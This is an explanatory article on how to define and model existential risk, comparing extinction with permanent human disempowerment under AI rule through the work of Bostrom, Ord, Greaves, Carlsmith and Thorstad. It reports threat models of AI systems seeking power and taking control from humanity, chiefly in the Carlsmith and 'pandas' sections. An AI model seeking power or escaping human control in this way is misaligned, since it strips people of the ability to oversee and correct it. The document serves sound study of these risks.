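# Extinction or Loss of Control: How to Model Existential Risk When Humanity Might Survive in a Diminished Role

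## What existential risk covers, and the outcomes in which humans survive

Existential risk is the risk of an existential catastrophe, an event or process that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of its potential for a good future. Philosophers and risk researchers apply the term to dangers such as nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence. People often use it casually to mean only the risk that everyone dies, but the written definitions have always covered more than extinction.

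Extinction is the death of every human being, whether or not there is a successor civilisation (one of AI systems or other beings that continues after humans die or lose control). Humans could also survive without control, living on but no longer able to meaningfully influence the course of civilisation. For example, eight billion people might live well, with good food and medicine, in a civilisation run by AI systems that no person, government or electorate can direct or replace. Disempowerment is the loss of that influence, and it is permanent if humans have no realistic way to regain it.

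Some published definitions treat both futures as the same kind of event, even though nobody in the second has to die early or go hungry. Under other definitions, whether they are the same kind depends on what the AI systems go on to do.

### Bostrom's definitions and Ord's

*Existential Risks* (2002), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, defined an existential risk as one that threatens to wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth, or to "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom classified risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal), and existential risks are those that are both global and terminal. His examples of terminal outcomes include fates other than death, such as a lifetime prison sentence for one person or permanent enslavement for a people. The concept therefore included, from the start, outcomes in which humanity survives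 in captivity, as long as the captivity is permanent. Bostrom classed a Nazi-style Reich that lasted ten years as horrible but endurable, because humanity could eventually recover.

Bostrom then sorted existential risks into four classes by outcome. In a bang, intelligent life dies out in a fairly sudden disaster. In a crunch, human life continues but never develops into posthumanity, a society with capacities far beyond the present ones. In a shriek, a posthuman world emerges but realises only a narrow band of what was possible and desirable. In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation drifts gradually and irrevocably away from nearly everything people value. He lists badly programmed superintelligence under two classes, as a bang if it annihilates humankind and as a shriek if it takes over and pursues its faulty goals.

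Eleven years later Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, revised both the definition and the classes. An existential risk was now one that threatened either to end Earth-originating intelligent life too early or to destroy, drastically and for good, its potential for "desirable future development". The new classes turn on technological maturity, the point at which a civilisation has close to the greatest economic productivity and control over nature that it could feasibly attain:

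- Human extinction: humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity.
- Permanent stagnation: humanity survives but never gets there, because it collapses and does not recover, levels off, or goes round an endless cycle of collapse and rebuilding.
- Flawed realisation: humanity gets there, but in a way that yields only a small part of the value it could have had, and nobody can feasibly put this right.
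- Subsequent ruination: humanity gets there with good prospects and later events ruin them for good.

Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life, not *Homo sapiens* specifically. If every human died and AI systems with lives worth having took over the planet, humanity in his sense would still exist. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, agrees that replacement by intelligent and sentient successors need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view. However, Bostrom's own example of a flawed realisation is a rich machine civilisation without consciousness.

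Bostrom's two definitions are about potential, and neither mentions control. On his terms, the situation of the eight billion comfortable people is an existential catastrophe if the AI systems waste most of what civilisation could have achieved, but it may not be one if they use that potential very well. Bostrom accepts that deciding between the two requires a judgement about what is valuable. He describes extinction and stagnation as purely descriptive classes, and flawed realisation and ruination as partly evaluative ones. Control enters his argument as a means. Since people may be badly confused about what is worth having, he sees great option value in keeping the ability to recognise value and steer towards it.

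The philosopher Toby Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, sorts catastrophes by the state in which they lock civilisation, meaning one it is extremely unlikely ever to leave. The three possibilities are a world without humans (extinction), a world without civilisation (unrecoverable collapse), and a world with civilisation intact but in a terrible form that holds little or no value (unrecoverable dystopia). He defines existential catastrophe more briefly than Bostrom does, as the destruction of humanity's longterm potential. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, a forum post that compares the two definitions, collects passages in which Ord explains the scope of his. Nearly complete destruction of that potential is enough, though he leaves the threshold vague. A slow process also qualifies, and he dates the catastrophe to the point of no return, even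 when the suffering comes later. If humanity's potential greatly exceeds its present state, locking in the present state would qualify too. Ord compares this to parents who choose not to educate their child. The child does not suffer at the time, but the long-run damage may already be settled.

Ord also divides dystopias by how many of their inhabitants want them. According to an EA Forum entry on dystopia, none of the inhabitants want an undesired dystopia, some want an enforced one, and most want a desired one. A comfortable world under AI direction could easily be a desired dystopia, with no resistance or complaints. Whether it counts as a dystopia at all depends on one's moral theory. Many people would call it a triumph if everyone, forever, lived as well as the most privileged citizens of today's richest countries, but according to the entry, a classical utilitarian might have to call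 that a dystopia because most of the attainable value would never be realized.

A recent preprint, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), distinguishes extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent human disempowerment without referring to value. It defines disempowerment as humanity's permanent loss of meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course, together with any realistic means of restoring it, "potentially despite continued biological survival and material prosperity". Under this definition, the second future becomes an existential outcome once humans can no longer realistically regain that influence, however well the AI systems behave afterwards. Bostrom, by contrast, could consider permanent machine rule a success if it produced enormous value.

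### The main outcomes with survivors

Bostrom, Greaves, and Sienicki and Sienicki together describe most of the ways people might live on after such an event. There are five main ones.

| Outcome | Who steers | How people live | What would make it permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapse without recovery | Surviving communities run their own affairs; nobody directs an advanced civilisation | Far fewer people, at subsistence level | Easily reached coal, oil and ores are gone, or tiny groups keep the knowledge to bring down any civilisation that re-emerges |
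| Permanent human dictatorship | One ruler or a small group, perhaps through control of the first superintelligence | Most people probably badly, though a regime could keep them content | Surveillance and mind control that make revolt impossible, with no rival state outside |
| Rule by AI that keeps humans alive | AI systems whose goals no human can change | Anywhere from misery to comfort, depending on those goals | An advantage in intelligence and power so large that no opposition could succeed |
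| Slow marginalisation amid wealth | AI systems and the institutions that depend on them, with no single ruler | Comfortably, with little say over anything large | People lose the decision rights, the alternatives and the institutions through which they could revise the arrangement |
| Erosion of what people value by competition | Nobody; the most competitive agents set the direction | Well at first, on a shrinking share of resources; perhaps not at all in the end | No authority exists that can restrain every competitor |

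The entry on AI rule has the least support in these texts. Bostrom's passage on flawed superintelligence leaves open what happens to humans, and Sienicki and Sienicki write more about how people would lose their influence than about how they would live afterwards.

Bostrom's account of competitive erosion starts with digital minds, which could copy and modify themselves almost at once, so selection among them would run much faster than biological evolution. Agents that spend everything on growth would grow faster than agents that spend part of their resources on things people now care about, such as play. If property rights hold nearly perfectly, the slower group keeps what it owns, but its share of the whole shrinks. Otherwise, it loses its possessions and eventually dies out. This resembles the difference between relative disempowerment, in which people stay well off but lose their share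 of influence, and absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer secure even basic needs. Taxing the fast growers would help only if every society did it, because any society that didn't would outcompete the rest. Bostrom therefore thinks the only escape may be a singleton, a world with one independent decision-maker at the highest level. A singleton could be a democratic world government or the dictatorship described in the table, and Bostrom concedes that global coordination strong enough to monitor everyone would, without safeguards, bring existential risks of its own.

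Each outcome needs its own argument for why it would be permanent. Bostrom says that one might expect survivors of a collapse to rebuild eventually, even after a global nuclear war, so anyone who predicts otherwise must explain why they would fail. He also doubts that humanity could stay on a plateau, or in a cycle of collapses, over very long periods, because the longer the period, the more likely it is that something breaks the pattern, upwards or downwards. A dictatorship or an AI system that actively defends its position is harder to dismiss on these grounds, since it would be working to prevent such a break.

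### Losing control to machines and losing it to a few people

Under a permanent dictatorship, some humans are still in charge. In 2002, Bostrom described a case in which a small group controls the first superintelligence and chooses its goals. The resulting world may reflect only the idiosyncratic values of the superintelligence's owners or designers. Whether he counted this as a shriek depended on those values.

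Disempowerment of humanity means that no person or group can meaningfully influence the course of civilisation any longer, while disempowerment of most people means that a few humans keep that influence and everyone else has lost it. The difference matters a good deal for humanity as a whole, though it may hardly matter to an ordinary person, who has no vote that counts and nowhere else to go whether a clique or a machine rules. Read literally, Sienicki and Sienicki's definition covers only disempowerment of humanity, because under a dictator part of humanity still steers civilisation.

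AI taking control from all humans and a few people using AI to take control from everyone else also call for different remedies. An AI system that reliably obeys its owner makes it less likely that humanity as a whole loses control, but a would-be dictator needs that same obedience. Estimates are easy to misread because the chance that AI takes control from all humans may not include the chance that ten people use AI to take control from everyone else. The two outcomes can also be hard to distinguish, since a dictator who relies on AI systems for every plan and report, and cannot check either, may be in charge in name only.

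### Three ways to model the risk

With an endpoint model, an analyst sorts futures into catastrophe and no catastrophe and estimates the probability of each. Bostrom's rule of thumb, Maxipok, relies on the same division. It recommends maximising the probability of an "OK outcome", which is any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. The analyst then only has to decide whether each of the two futures is a catastrophe, and if both are, they count the same. How much information this discards depends on how the value of possible futures is distributed. According to a claim known as Dichotomy, futures cluster at nearly worthless and very good, with little in between, and if that is right, sorting them into two categories loses little.

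A trajectory model compares whole paths of value over time, so losses come in degrees. If $v(t)$ is the value that exists at time $t$, the model compares the total, $\int v(t)\,dt$, over the whole future. Extinction with no successors would take $v(t)$ to roughly zero from some date onwards. Comfortable survival without control might hold it at a tenth or half of what it would otherwise have been, or conceivably above what humans would have achieved. A loss of half is hard to place in a scheme with only two categories. Convergence Analysis would call it a "non-existential trajectory change" rather than an "existential catastrophe", but warns that non-existential does not mean unimportant. Bostrom's thinking is partly similar. He compares humanity to a rocket in mid-air, which can save fuel by hovering but will crash when the fuel runs out. He wants the rocket to reach a sustainable trajectory,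 even if that means burning fuel faster for a while.

The third approach models the transition itself. A transition model describes how a society moves from human direction to something else, including the thresholds beyond which return becomes much harder and the feedback by which one step makes the next more likely. Sienicki and Sienicki sketch one such sequence: AI systems acquire authority over consequential decisions, meaningful human agency erodes, the realistic means of restoring it disappear, and the loss becomes permanent. This can happen without a disaster to set it off. They argue that each step needs its own evidence, and that delegation alone proves little while people keep effective decision rights and can still replace the systems they rely on. The description of a comfortable future with eight billion people is therefore incomplete, because two societies could have the same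 living standards and the same machines making the same decisions, while people in only one of them could still take those decisions back.

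## The case for modelling existential risk as an endpoint

An endpoint model cannot represent the difference between those two societies because it leaves out how a catastrophe comes about. Analysts have defined catastrophe in two ways. Some count only human extinction. Others count any permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, which puts survival without control in the same category as extinction.

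### Counting only extinction

Extinction is easy to define because either some humans are alive or none are, and people with otherwise very different views would agree on whether it had happened. Disempowerment is harder to define. Bales argues in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that philosophers need to work out what disempowerment means, and what would have to be true for powerful AI to cause it, before anyone can judge how likely an AI takeover is.

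Extinction is also permanent, whereas any outcome with survivors needs a separate argument to show that it is permanent. Greaves mentions that a quantum fluctuation could in principle restore humanity atom by atom after extinction, but this is too unlikely to matter for planning.

Extinction is bad on almost every moral view, at least when it comes through the deaths of everyone alive. Greaves lists the exceptions. Some people prioritize reducing suffering so strongly that an early end might not be bad on their view, and others think humans harm animals so much that the world would be better off without us. It is also unclear how bad extinction is if there is no moral reason to create happy people. But that doubt is about people who would never be born, and a disaster that kills everyone would also kill the eight billion people who already exist.

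In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that preventing catastrophes can be worth the money even for a government that considers only its own citizens alive today. They consider a ten-year package of US government measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters, including prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, and AI safety research. They estimate that the package would cost less than $400 billion and assume that it would cut the chance of a disaster that kills at least five billion people by 0.1 percentage points over the decade. With a world population below nine billion, each American would have at least a 5/9 chance of dying in such a disaster, so the package would save about 180,000 American lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, the low end of the range that the US Department of Transportation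 uses, that is worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, of which about $517 billion goes to Americans alive today, which is still more than the package would cost.

The result depends heavily on the 0.1 points, which Shulman and Thornley defend as a low bar but don't derive. Their best estimate is 0.5. The result also covers disasters short of extinction, since one that killed five billion people could leave billions alive.

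Their treatment of AI is even less precise. To show that the danger is large, they combine Ord's estimates for the next hundred years (10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war) into a 17% chance of a disaster on this scale. But Ord's 10% is for existential catastrophe from AI, which includes futures in which most people live. A measure that only prevented a loss of control in which people still lived comfortably would save no lives, so it would have no value in this calculation. On the cautious figures, the benefits to living Americans would fall below $400 billion if more than about 23% of the 0.1-percentage-point reduction came from cases without mass death. So the argument strongly supports preventing extinction, but it gives almost no support to preventing a future in which eight billion people live well without being in control.

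Rivals may also find it easier to cooperate against extinction than against other outcomes, because extinction leaves no winner. A ruler who expects to hold power might welcome a permanent dictatorship, and some people would happily hand civilisation over to wise machines. In May 2023 the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to Scientific American's *AI Is an Existential Threat*, the leaders of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all signed it, although their companies compete directly. This is modest evidence, because signing required little of them and committed nobody to any particular measure.

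Some people who worry about a gradual loss of control still put extinction first. Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026) was written by someone who also worked on gradual disempowerment, the idea that humans could lose influence step by step without a sudden takeover. The essay says humanity will more likely than not be completely disempowered and go extinct, and argues that other efforts at resilience are "meaningless if humanity goes extinct". An extinction-only model leaves out very little for someone who expects a loss of control to end in everyone's death.

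### Counting every destruction of potential

Counting only extinction is misleading when an intervention replaces one terrible outcome with another. If a safety technique turned a 10% chance of extinction into a 10% chance of permanent enslavement, an analyst who counted only extinction would record a complete success. But if the two outcomes are about equally bad, nothing has improved, and a model meant to guide decisions should show that.

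Much of the literature on AI therefore uses the wider endpoint. The position paper *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* calls the permanent disempowerment of humanity an existential catastrophe in its own right. In *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI*, Dung (2024) argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100, treating extinction as one example of disempowerment.

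Greaves considers several definitions of a wider endpoint. The simplest is the extinction of the human species, which has to be narrowed to premature extinction because humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only from the heat death of the universe. The definition also has to allow for successors of equal moral standing, so Greaves arrives at the premature extinction of "Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life". This still leaves out a nuclear war whose survivors never rebuild, a permanent totalitarian regime, and climate change that shrinks the population Earth can support without bringing extinction any closer.

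She next tries defining an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future, where that value is whatever the world would lose if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly. One drawback is that nobody could be sure at the time whether a catastrophe had happened, since a takeover that looked permanent might collapse after a decade. The definition also covers innocent acts. Helping a stranger across the road shifts later events by a few seconds, which eventually changes who is born. If one of those people founds a permanent dictatorship a century later, helping the stranger was an existential catastrophe by this definition.

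Using expected value avoids this, because nobody could have foreseen the dictator. Let $V$ be the value of the future and $p$ the probabilities that the available evidence supports. On Greaves's next candidate, an event $C$ is an existential catastrophe if

$$E[V,p]-E[V,p(\cdot\mid C)]>\alpha\,\big(E[V,p]-E[V,p(\cdot\mid X)]\big)$$

where $X$ is immediate, painless extinction and $\alpha$ is a large fraction. The left side is the expected value lost when one learns that $C$ happens, and the bracket on the right is what extinction would cost.

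This definition does not distinguish events that cause a catastrophe from events that are only evidence of one. Greaves describes a dictatorship that advanced AI has made impossible to overthrow, although only its inner circle knows this. The rest of the population keeps hoping until it discovers the truth. Expected value then falls sharply, so the discovery counts as an existential catastrophe, even though the damage happened when the regime took over. The case matters for AI because people could believe they can take back control long after they have lost the chance.

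To solve this problem, Greaves replaces ordinary conditional probability with counterfactual imaging, which roughly shifts probability according to what an event would cause and ignores what it reveals. Discovering a lock-in doesn't cause it, so the discovery no longer counts as a catastrophe. Past events still produce an awkward result. If everyone has known since 2010 that a lock-in occurred, supposing in 2023 that it occurred changes no probabilities, so the lock-in is not a catastrophe by the evidence of 2023. Greaves suggests judging such an event by the evidence from before it happened. She also considers using objective chances instead of evidence, but then someone has to specify whether the relevant chances are those of biology, psychology, politics or some other level of description.

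Bostrom and Ord define existential catastrophe in terms of lost potential. If potential means the value of the best future that is still possible, it hardly ever falls. Greaves gives the example of a global dictatorship with a 1% chance of being overthrown. The best possible future is as good as before, even though humanity has lost nearly all of its prospects. Potential could also mean the expected value of the future if humanity acts as well as it can. But many existential catastrophes are frightening because humanity probably won't act well, and this definition excludes that possibility. Greaves concludes that potential, properly understood, amounts to expected value.

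Another of her cases shows why a definition may also need to require permanence. In it, a sadist creates an astronomical number of people this century, tortures them all, and dies, after which life returns to normal. The loss of expected value could be as large as from extinction, even though humanity's later prospects are unchanged.

The choice of $\alpha$ can matter a lot when humanity survives without control. Greaves says that 90% would do and that 50% would also be reasonable. Suppose AI systems take over, keep everyone comfortable, and preserve a fifth of the expected value of humanity's future. The loss is 80%, so the takeover is an existential catastrophe if $\alpha$ is 50% but not if it is 90%. If Dichotomy is right, few futures involve losses between 50% and 90%, and the choice hardly matters.

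### Carlsmith's sixth premise

The best-known argument that AI could permanently disempower humanity includes an explicit premise that this would be an existential catastrophe. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) sets out six premises, each conditional on the ones before it: (1) by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan, understand power and outperform the best humans at important tasks; (2) there will be strong incentives to build them; (3) it will be much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy; (4) some deployed systems will seek power in ways that do great damage; (5) this will grow until it permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity; and (6) this disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities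 he gave these premises to get about 5% by 2070, and in May 2022 he raised his estimate to above 10%.

He spends most of his report on the second to fifth premises and discusses the sixth only briefly. He defines an existential catastrophe as, roughly, an event that drastically reduces the value of the paths civilisation could realistically follow. He therefore treats losing control and losing value as separate, and the sixth premise connects them. He doesn't assume that humans should always keep power. His premise covers unintended disempowerment by AI systems that humans no longer control.

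Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, lists some ways to reject Carlsmith's sixth premise. One could hold that adding happy people doesn't make the world better, that our descendants might suffer, or that posthuman replacements might be wiser and more numerous than we are. He presents all of these as reasons why "a future without humanity" might not be catastrophic. But the premise also covers futures in which humans survive, and someone who denies that extinction is bad could still think it terrible for living people to lose control of their world.

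Thorstad himself objects to an earlier step in the argument. He accepts that power helps with many goals but denies that most agents would pursue it to a catastrophic degree. He says money would be useful to him, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. To reach Carlsmith's endpoint, AI systems must care so little about the consequences that they would accept disempowering humanity to gain power, which is far more extreme than wanting somewhat more power than their designers intended.

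Carlsmith also briefly describes cases in the middle, where humans keep some power but can't take back what misaligned AI systems have seized. He thinks such a situation would already be dire and doubts that it would last. An endpoint model has to count it as either a catastrophe or a success.

### What it is worth to cut the risk for one century

Once the endpoint is fixed, the model can be very simple. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad takes a version from Ord in which each century that humanity survives is worth $v$, each century carries the same risk $r$ of catastrophe, and nothing of value follows a catastrophe. Humanity gets through the first century with probability $1-r$, through the first two with probability $(1-r)^2$, and so on. The expected value of the future is

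$$v\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}(1-r)^i=\frac{v(1-r)}{r}.$$

The future is worth only four centuries like the present one if the risk is 20% per century, but 999 if the risk is 0.1%.

Now suppose that someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction $f$, from $r$ to $(1-f)r$, and leaves all later risks as they were. The chance of surviving this century rises by $fr$. Surviving it is worth $v$ for the century itself plus $v(1-r)/r$ for everything that follows, which comes to $v/r$. The gain is

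$$fr\times\frac{v}{r}=fv.$$

The result does not depend on the risk $r$. Halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human life, whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. When the risk is higher, halving it removes more risk, but the future saved is shorter in exact proportion. Even eliminating this century's risk is worth only $v$.

This is awkward for people who think both that existential risk is very high and that reducing it is astronomically important. Measuring reductions in percentage points makes the problem worse. Cutting this century's risk by one point is worth $0.05v$ when the risk is 20% and $0.5v$ when it is 2%, so a point is worth less when the risk is higher. Thorstad also lets the value of a century grow in proportion to the number of centuries that have passed. A 10% cut in this century's risk is then worth $0.5v$ at a risk of 20% and $50v$ at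 a risk of 0.2%. If value grows with the square of that number, the two figures rise to $4.5v$ and $49{,}950v$. Growth can make risk reduction enormously valuable, but it helps far more when the risk is low. Without growth, even a policy that cut the risk by 10% in every century would be worth only five-ninths of $v$ at a constant risk of 20%.

### If the dangerous period ends

The obvious reply is that the risk won't stay constant. The astronomer Carl Sagan thought that technological civilisations pass through a time of perils, in which they have the power to destroy themselves but haven't yet learned to control it. If humanity gets through, the risk may fall sharply and the future may be very long.

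Suppose the perils last $N$ centuries at risk $r$, after which the risk drops to $r_l$. Life after the perils is worth $V_{\text{SAFE}}=v(1-r_l)/r_l$, and Thorstad shows that cutting this century's risk by $f$ is worth

$$fv\,[1-(1-r)^N]+fr(1-r)^{N-1}V_{\text{SAFE}}.$$

The left-hand term can never exceed $v$, but the right-hand term can be huge because it contains the whole safe future multiplied by the extra chance of reaching it. If the risk is 20% per century during two centuries of peril and 0.1% per century afterwards, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth $16v$, or $160v$ if the later risk is 0.01%. (The paper's prose gives 160 centuries for the first case, but its formula and table both give 16.)

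So the reply can work only if the perils are short and the risk afterwards is extremely low. If the perils last ten centuries, $16v$ shrinks to $2.8v$, and if they last fifty, it shrinks to $0.1v$. Thorstad compares someone who faces a 20% chance of death on each day of a weekend with someone who faces it every day for a year. The first should put great effort into staying alive, while the second is almost certain to die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time left.

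Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting such a fall in risk. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but neither explains how this would cut the risk by several orders of magnitude. Spreading to other planets protects against asteroids, but Ord puts all natural risk this century at about one in 10,000, compared with one in six for existential risk overall. A few Martian colonists also would not stop a superintelligence that already controlled Earth. Thorstad takes an economic argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner more seriously. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so a society that allocates its resources optimally shifts them towards safety. However, the biggest dangers come more from new technology than from consumption, and countries tend to underspend on safety because most of the benefit goes to others.

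Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that AI ends the perils by putting civilisation under a single controller able to manage every other risk. This case matters most for survival without control, because the controller might be an AI system that nobody can remove. An analyst who counts only extinction would conclude that the risk had fallen to almost nothing, but one who uses the wider endpoint might say the catastrophe had already happened.

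### Successors and pandas

The two endpoints differ most clearly for futures in which either humans or a worthwhile civilisation survives, but not both. One example is a flourishing successor civilisation with no humans left. In the opposite case, humans do not go extinct, but AI systems keep them as people keep giant pandas. People set aside reserves for pandas, breed them in zoos and punish poachers, but the pandas have no say in any of this, and their future depends on what people continue to want.

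Humanity could be disempowered by many competing AI systems, without any one of them being in charge. Carlsmith points out that chimpanzees are disempowered relative to humans even though no one person or institution rules the world.

| Future | Counting only human extinction | Greaves's amended extinction definition | Counting loss of most expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills everyone and creates nothing of value | Catastrophe | Catastrophe, unless the AI systems are intelligent and sentient | Catastrophe |
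| AI kills everyone and sentient successors flourish | Catastrophe | No catastrophe | No catastrophe |
| AI keeps humans like pandas and wastes the rest of the future | No catastrophe | No catastrophe | Catastrophe |
| AI keeps humans like pandas and fills the rest of the future with good lives | No catastrophe | No catastrophe | No catastrophe |

Humans are permanently disempowered in every row, so Carlsmith's sixth premise depends partly on the second and fourth rows being unlikely. Under an extinction-only endpoint, moving the world from the first row to the third counts as a success because it saves every human life. Most people would consider that an extraordinary achievement, but it would change very little for someone who counts expected value over the whole future.

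### What a single probability hides

Suppose two forecasters each give a 10% chance of existential catastrophe from AI. One means a 9% chance that everyone dies and a 1% chance that humans survive without control, and the other means the reverse. They give the same total but disagree about whether people would survive the catastrophe. Carlsmith's estimate of above 10% doesn't separate these outcomes, because it covers disempowerment, which he thinks can come about through extinction or through peaceful means such as selling people valuable services.

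A single figure can also be misleading about time. Bostrom calculated that if Earth could support $10^{16}$ future lives, reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth a hundred million lives. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, objects that this calculation uses the total risk over humanity's whole future, here a billion years. Even a one in a hundred million chance of surviving that long would require keeping the risk below about two in a million in every century. A change that looks tiny as a single probability would therefore require a very large reduction in risk, mostly in centuries that nobody alive today can influence.

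Thorstad's *Three mistakes* treats every existential catastrophe as an extinction, partly because many of the estimates it examines do the same, partly because on many views little value would remain anyway, and partly to keep the mathematics manageable. But survivors are easy to add to the constant-risk model. Let $L$ be the total value of the future after a catastrophe that leaves survivors, and suppose it is the same whenever the catastrophe strikes. The future is then worth $v(1-r)/r+L$. Cutting this century's risk is still worth $fv$, because under constant risk the catastrophe comes sooner or later and prevention only postpones it.

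The answer changes if there is a time of perils. If the perils threaten a loss of control and the only danger afterwards is extinction, $V_{\text{SAFE}}$ in Thorstad's formula becomes $V_{\text{SAFE}}-L$. The value in the $16v$ example would fall to about $8v$ if the survivors' future were worth half as much as the safe one, and to almost nothing if it were worth just as much. Two people could therefore agree on every probability in the model and still disagree by a factor of a hundred about what prevention is worth.

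## The case for modelling it as a change in humanity's long-run trajectory

A trajectory model can accommodate this disagreement because it treats loss as a matter of degree. The philosopher Nick Beckstead argued for this approach in May 2013, in response to Bostrom's case for putting existential risk first.

Beckstead agreed with Bostrom that the distant future matters far more than the short-term effects of what people do now. But he thought this supported the broader conclusion that people should judge actions by how they change the world's long-run development. They could change it by preventing a catastrophe, but also by making life slightly better in every later century, since the future could fall short in the quality of lives as well as their number. The EA Forum's entry *Trajectory change* uses the term for any persistent change to "total value at every point in the long-term future".

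Some of these changes are tiny, such as Beckstead's example of losing a well-loved species of dolphin. Preventing extinction would be better than making the future a millionth better, but actions can fail, so their chances of success matter too. One chance in a hundred of making the whole future a millionth better is worth ten times as much as one chance in a billion of preventing extinction. We can't infer from the size of the future which of these the real options resemble.

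Bostrom replied that many trajectory changes already count as existential catastrophes, because getting permanently stuck in a much worse state is one. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), by the philosopher William MacAskill and Assadi, quotes the central passage of his reply. Bostrom wrote that the concept of existential catastrophe is most useful if likely futures "fall relatively sharply into two distinct categories", very good ones and very bad ones, and less useful if many plausible futures lie in between. He thought extinction fitted the two categories well, and that many sufficiently good civilisations might approach the best possible course over time. He and Beckstead therefore agreed that the question would be settled by how value is distributed across possible futures.

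### The area under a curve

Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, gives the idea a mathematical form. He plots $v(t)$, the value of humanity at each moment, from the present at $t=0$ to humanity's end at $t=\tau$. The value of the future is the area under the curve,

$$V=\int_0^{\tau}v(t)\,dt=\bar v\,\tau,$$

where $\bar v$ is the average height. For a classical utilitarian, the height is the total happiness minus suffering at that moment, but it could also include knowledge, art or equality. Value only has to be something one can add up, and each part of it has to belong to a particular time. This excludes some moral views, such as the view that what matters is the average wellbeing of everyone who will ever live.

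Ord gives value the same weight whenever it occurs. At the 7% annual discount rate that Shulman and Thornley used for government spending, a benefit a hundred years away would count about 1/870 as much as the same benefit today, so the long run would hardly matter. Ord replies that economists discount money largely because people can invest it and because richer people get less out of each extra dollar, and neither reason applies to value itself. People also seem roughly indifferent to timing when the benefits go to others.

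He then works out how simple changes to the curve affect the area under it. An advancement brings all progress forward by a short time $\delta t$, which shifts the curve to the left. Humanity then skips the next $\delta t$ at about today's level of value, $v_0$. If its end date is fixed, perhaps because the sun burns out, it also gets an extra $\delta t$ at the final level, $v_\tau$. The advancement is worth the difference between this gain and loss, which doesn't depend on how long the future lasts. But if humanity's own technology causes the end, faster progress may bring that forward too. In that case, humanity loses $\delta t$ at today's level and gains nothing in return.

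A speed-up compresses the curve, so that humanity achieves in 100 years what would have taken 101, and in 1,000 years what would have taken 1,010. A gain adds a fixed amount of value at every moment, for example by saving an ecosystem that would otherwise have vanished permanently. An enhancement multiplies the value of every moment, for example by making everyone's life 1% better.

| Change | New curve | Approximate change in total value |
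|---|---|---|
| Advancement, fixed end date | $v(t+\delta t)$ | $(v_\tau-v_0)\,\delta t$ |
| Advancement, end comes sooner too | $v(t+\delta t)$ | $-v_0\,\delta t$ |
| Speed-up, fixed end date | $v(\gamma_t t)$ | $(v_\tau-\bar v)(1-1/\gamma_t)\,\tau$ |
| Speed-up, end comes sooner too | $v(\gamma_t t)$ | $-\bar v\,(1-1/\gamma_t)\,\tau$ |
| Gain | $v(t)+\delta v$ | $\tau\,\delta v$ |
| Enhancement | $\gamma_v\,v(t)$ | $(\gamma_v-1)\,\bar v\,\tau$ |
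| Better chance of surviving a near-term catastrophe | Same curve, more likely to happen | $(\gamma_p-1)\,\bar v\,\tau$ |

To compare these with reducing existential risk, Ord treats the risk as a single danger in the near future and sets the value of a catastrophe at zero. Suppose the risk is 20% and someone raises the chance of survival from 80% to 81%. That multiplies the expected value of the future by $\gamma_p=81/80$, or 1.0125. An enhancement of 1.25% has the same effect.

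The other changes usually do worse. If humanity will last a million years, most of them on a high plateau, bringing all progress forward by a year would be worth about as much as raising the chance of survival by one part in a million. But it might take something like a year's effort from everyone alive, and raising the chance of survival by that much sounds far easier. A speed-up is worth almost nothing on a plateau, because the final level is about the same as the average. A gain can matter a lot if the future resembles the present, but it matters very little if average value rises a billionfold, which Ord considers quite possible.

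Enhancements are therefore the main rival to reducing existential risk, but only if they are permanent and would never have happened otherwise. Most improvements don't meet these conditions. Farming began independently in at least five places, so the first farmers probably only made it happen sooner. Ord thinks enhancements meet the conditions most easily just before a lock-in, for example when someone improves humanity's guiding values shortly before those values become fixed. An existential catastrophe meets them almost automatically, because its definition requires the loss to be irreversible or nearly so.

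Ord's comparison holds even if the danger persists. *High risk, low reward* showed that cutting this century's risk is worth much less if later centuries are just as dangerous, but persistent risk reduces the value of a lasting enhancement by the same proportion. At a constant risk of 20% per century, raising this century's chance of survival from 80% to 81% adds the value of a twentieth of a century in expectation, and so does making every century 1.25% better.

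### Survivors on a lower curve

If humans survive without control, the curve doesn't end, but its height probably changes. Suppose they lose control at time $T$ and the world afterwards produces a fraction $s$ of the value it would otherwise have produced. The loss is

$$(1-s)\int_T^{\tau}v(t)\,dt.$$

If $T$ is soon compared with the length of the future, this is close to $(1-s)V$. Preventing a loss of control that preserves half the value is then worth half as much as preventing extinction, for the same reduction in probability. Ord approximates the remaining value as zero, which works well for severe catastrophes. He considers a tenth to be about the most value that could remain after an existential catastrophe, and counting that tenth as zero makes prevention look only slightly better than it is. If survivors keep half the value, the same approximation would make prevention look twice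 as good as it is.

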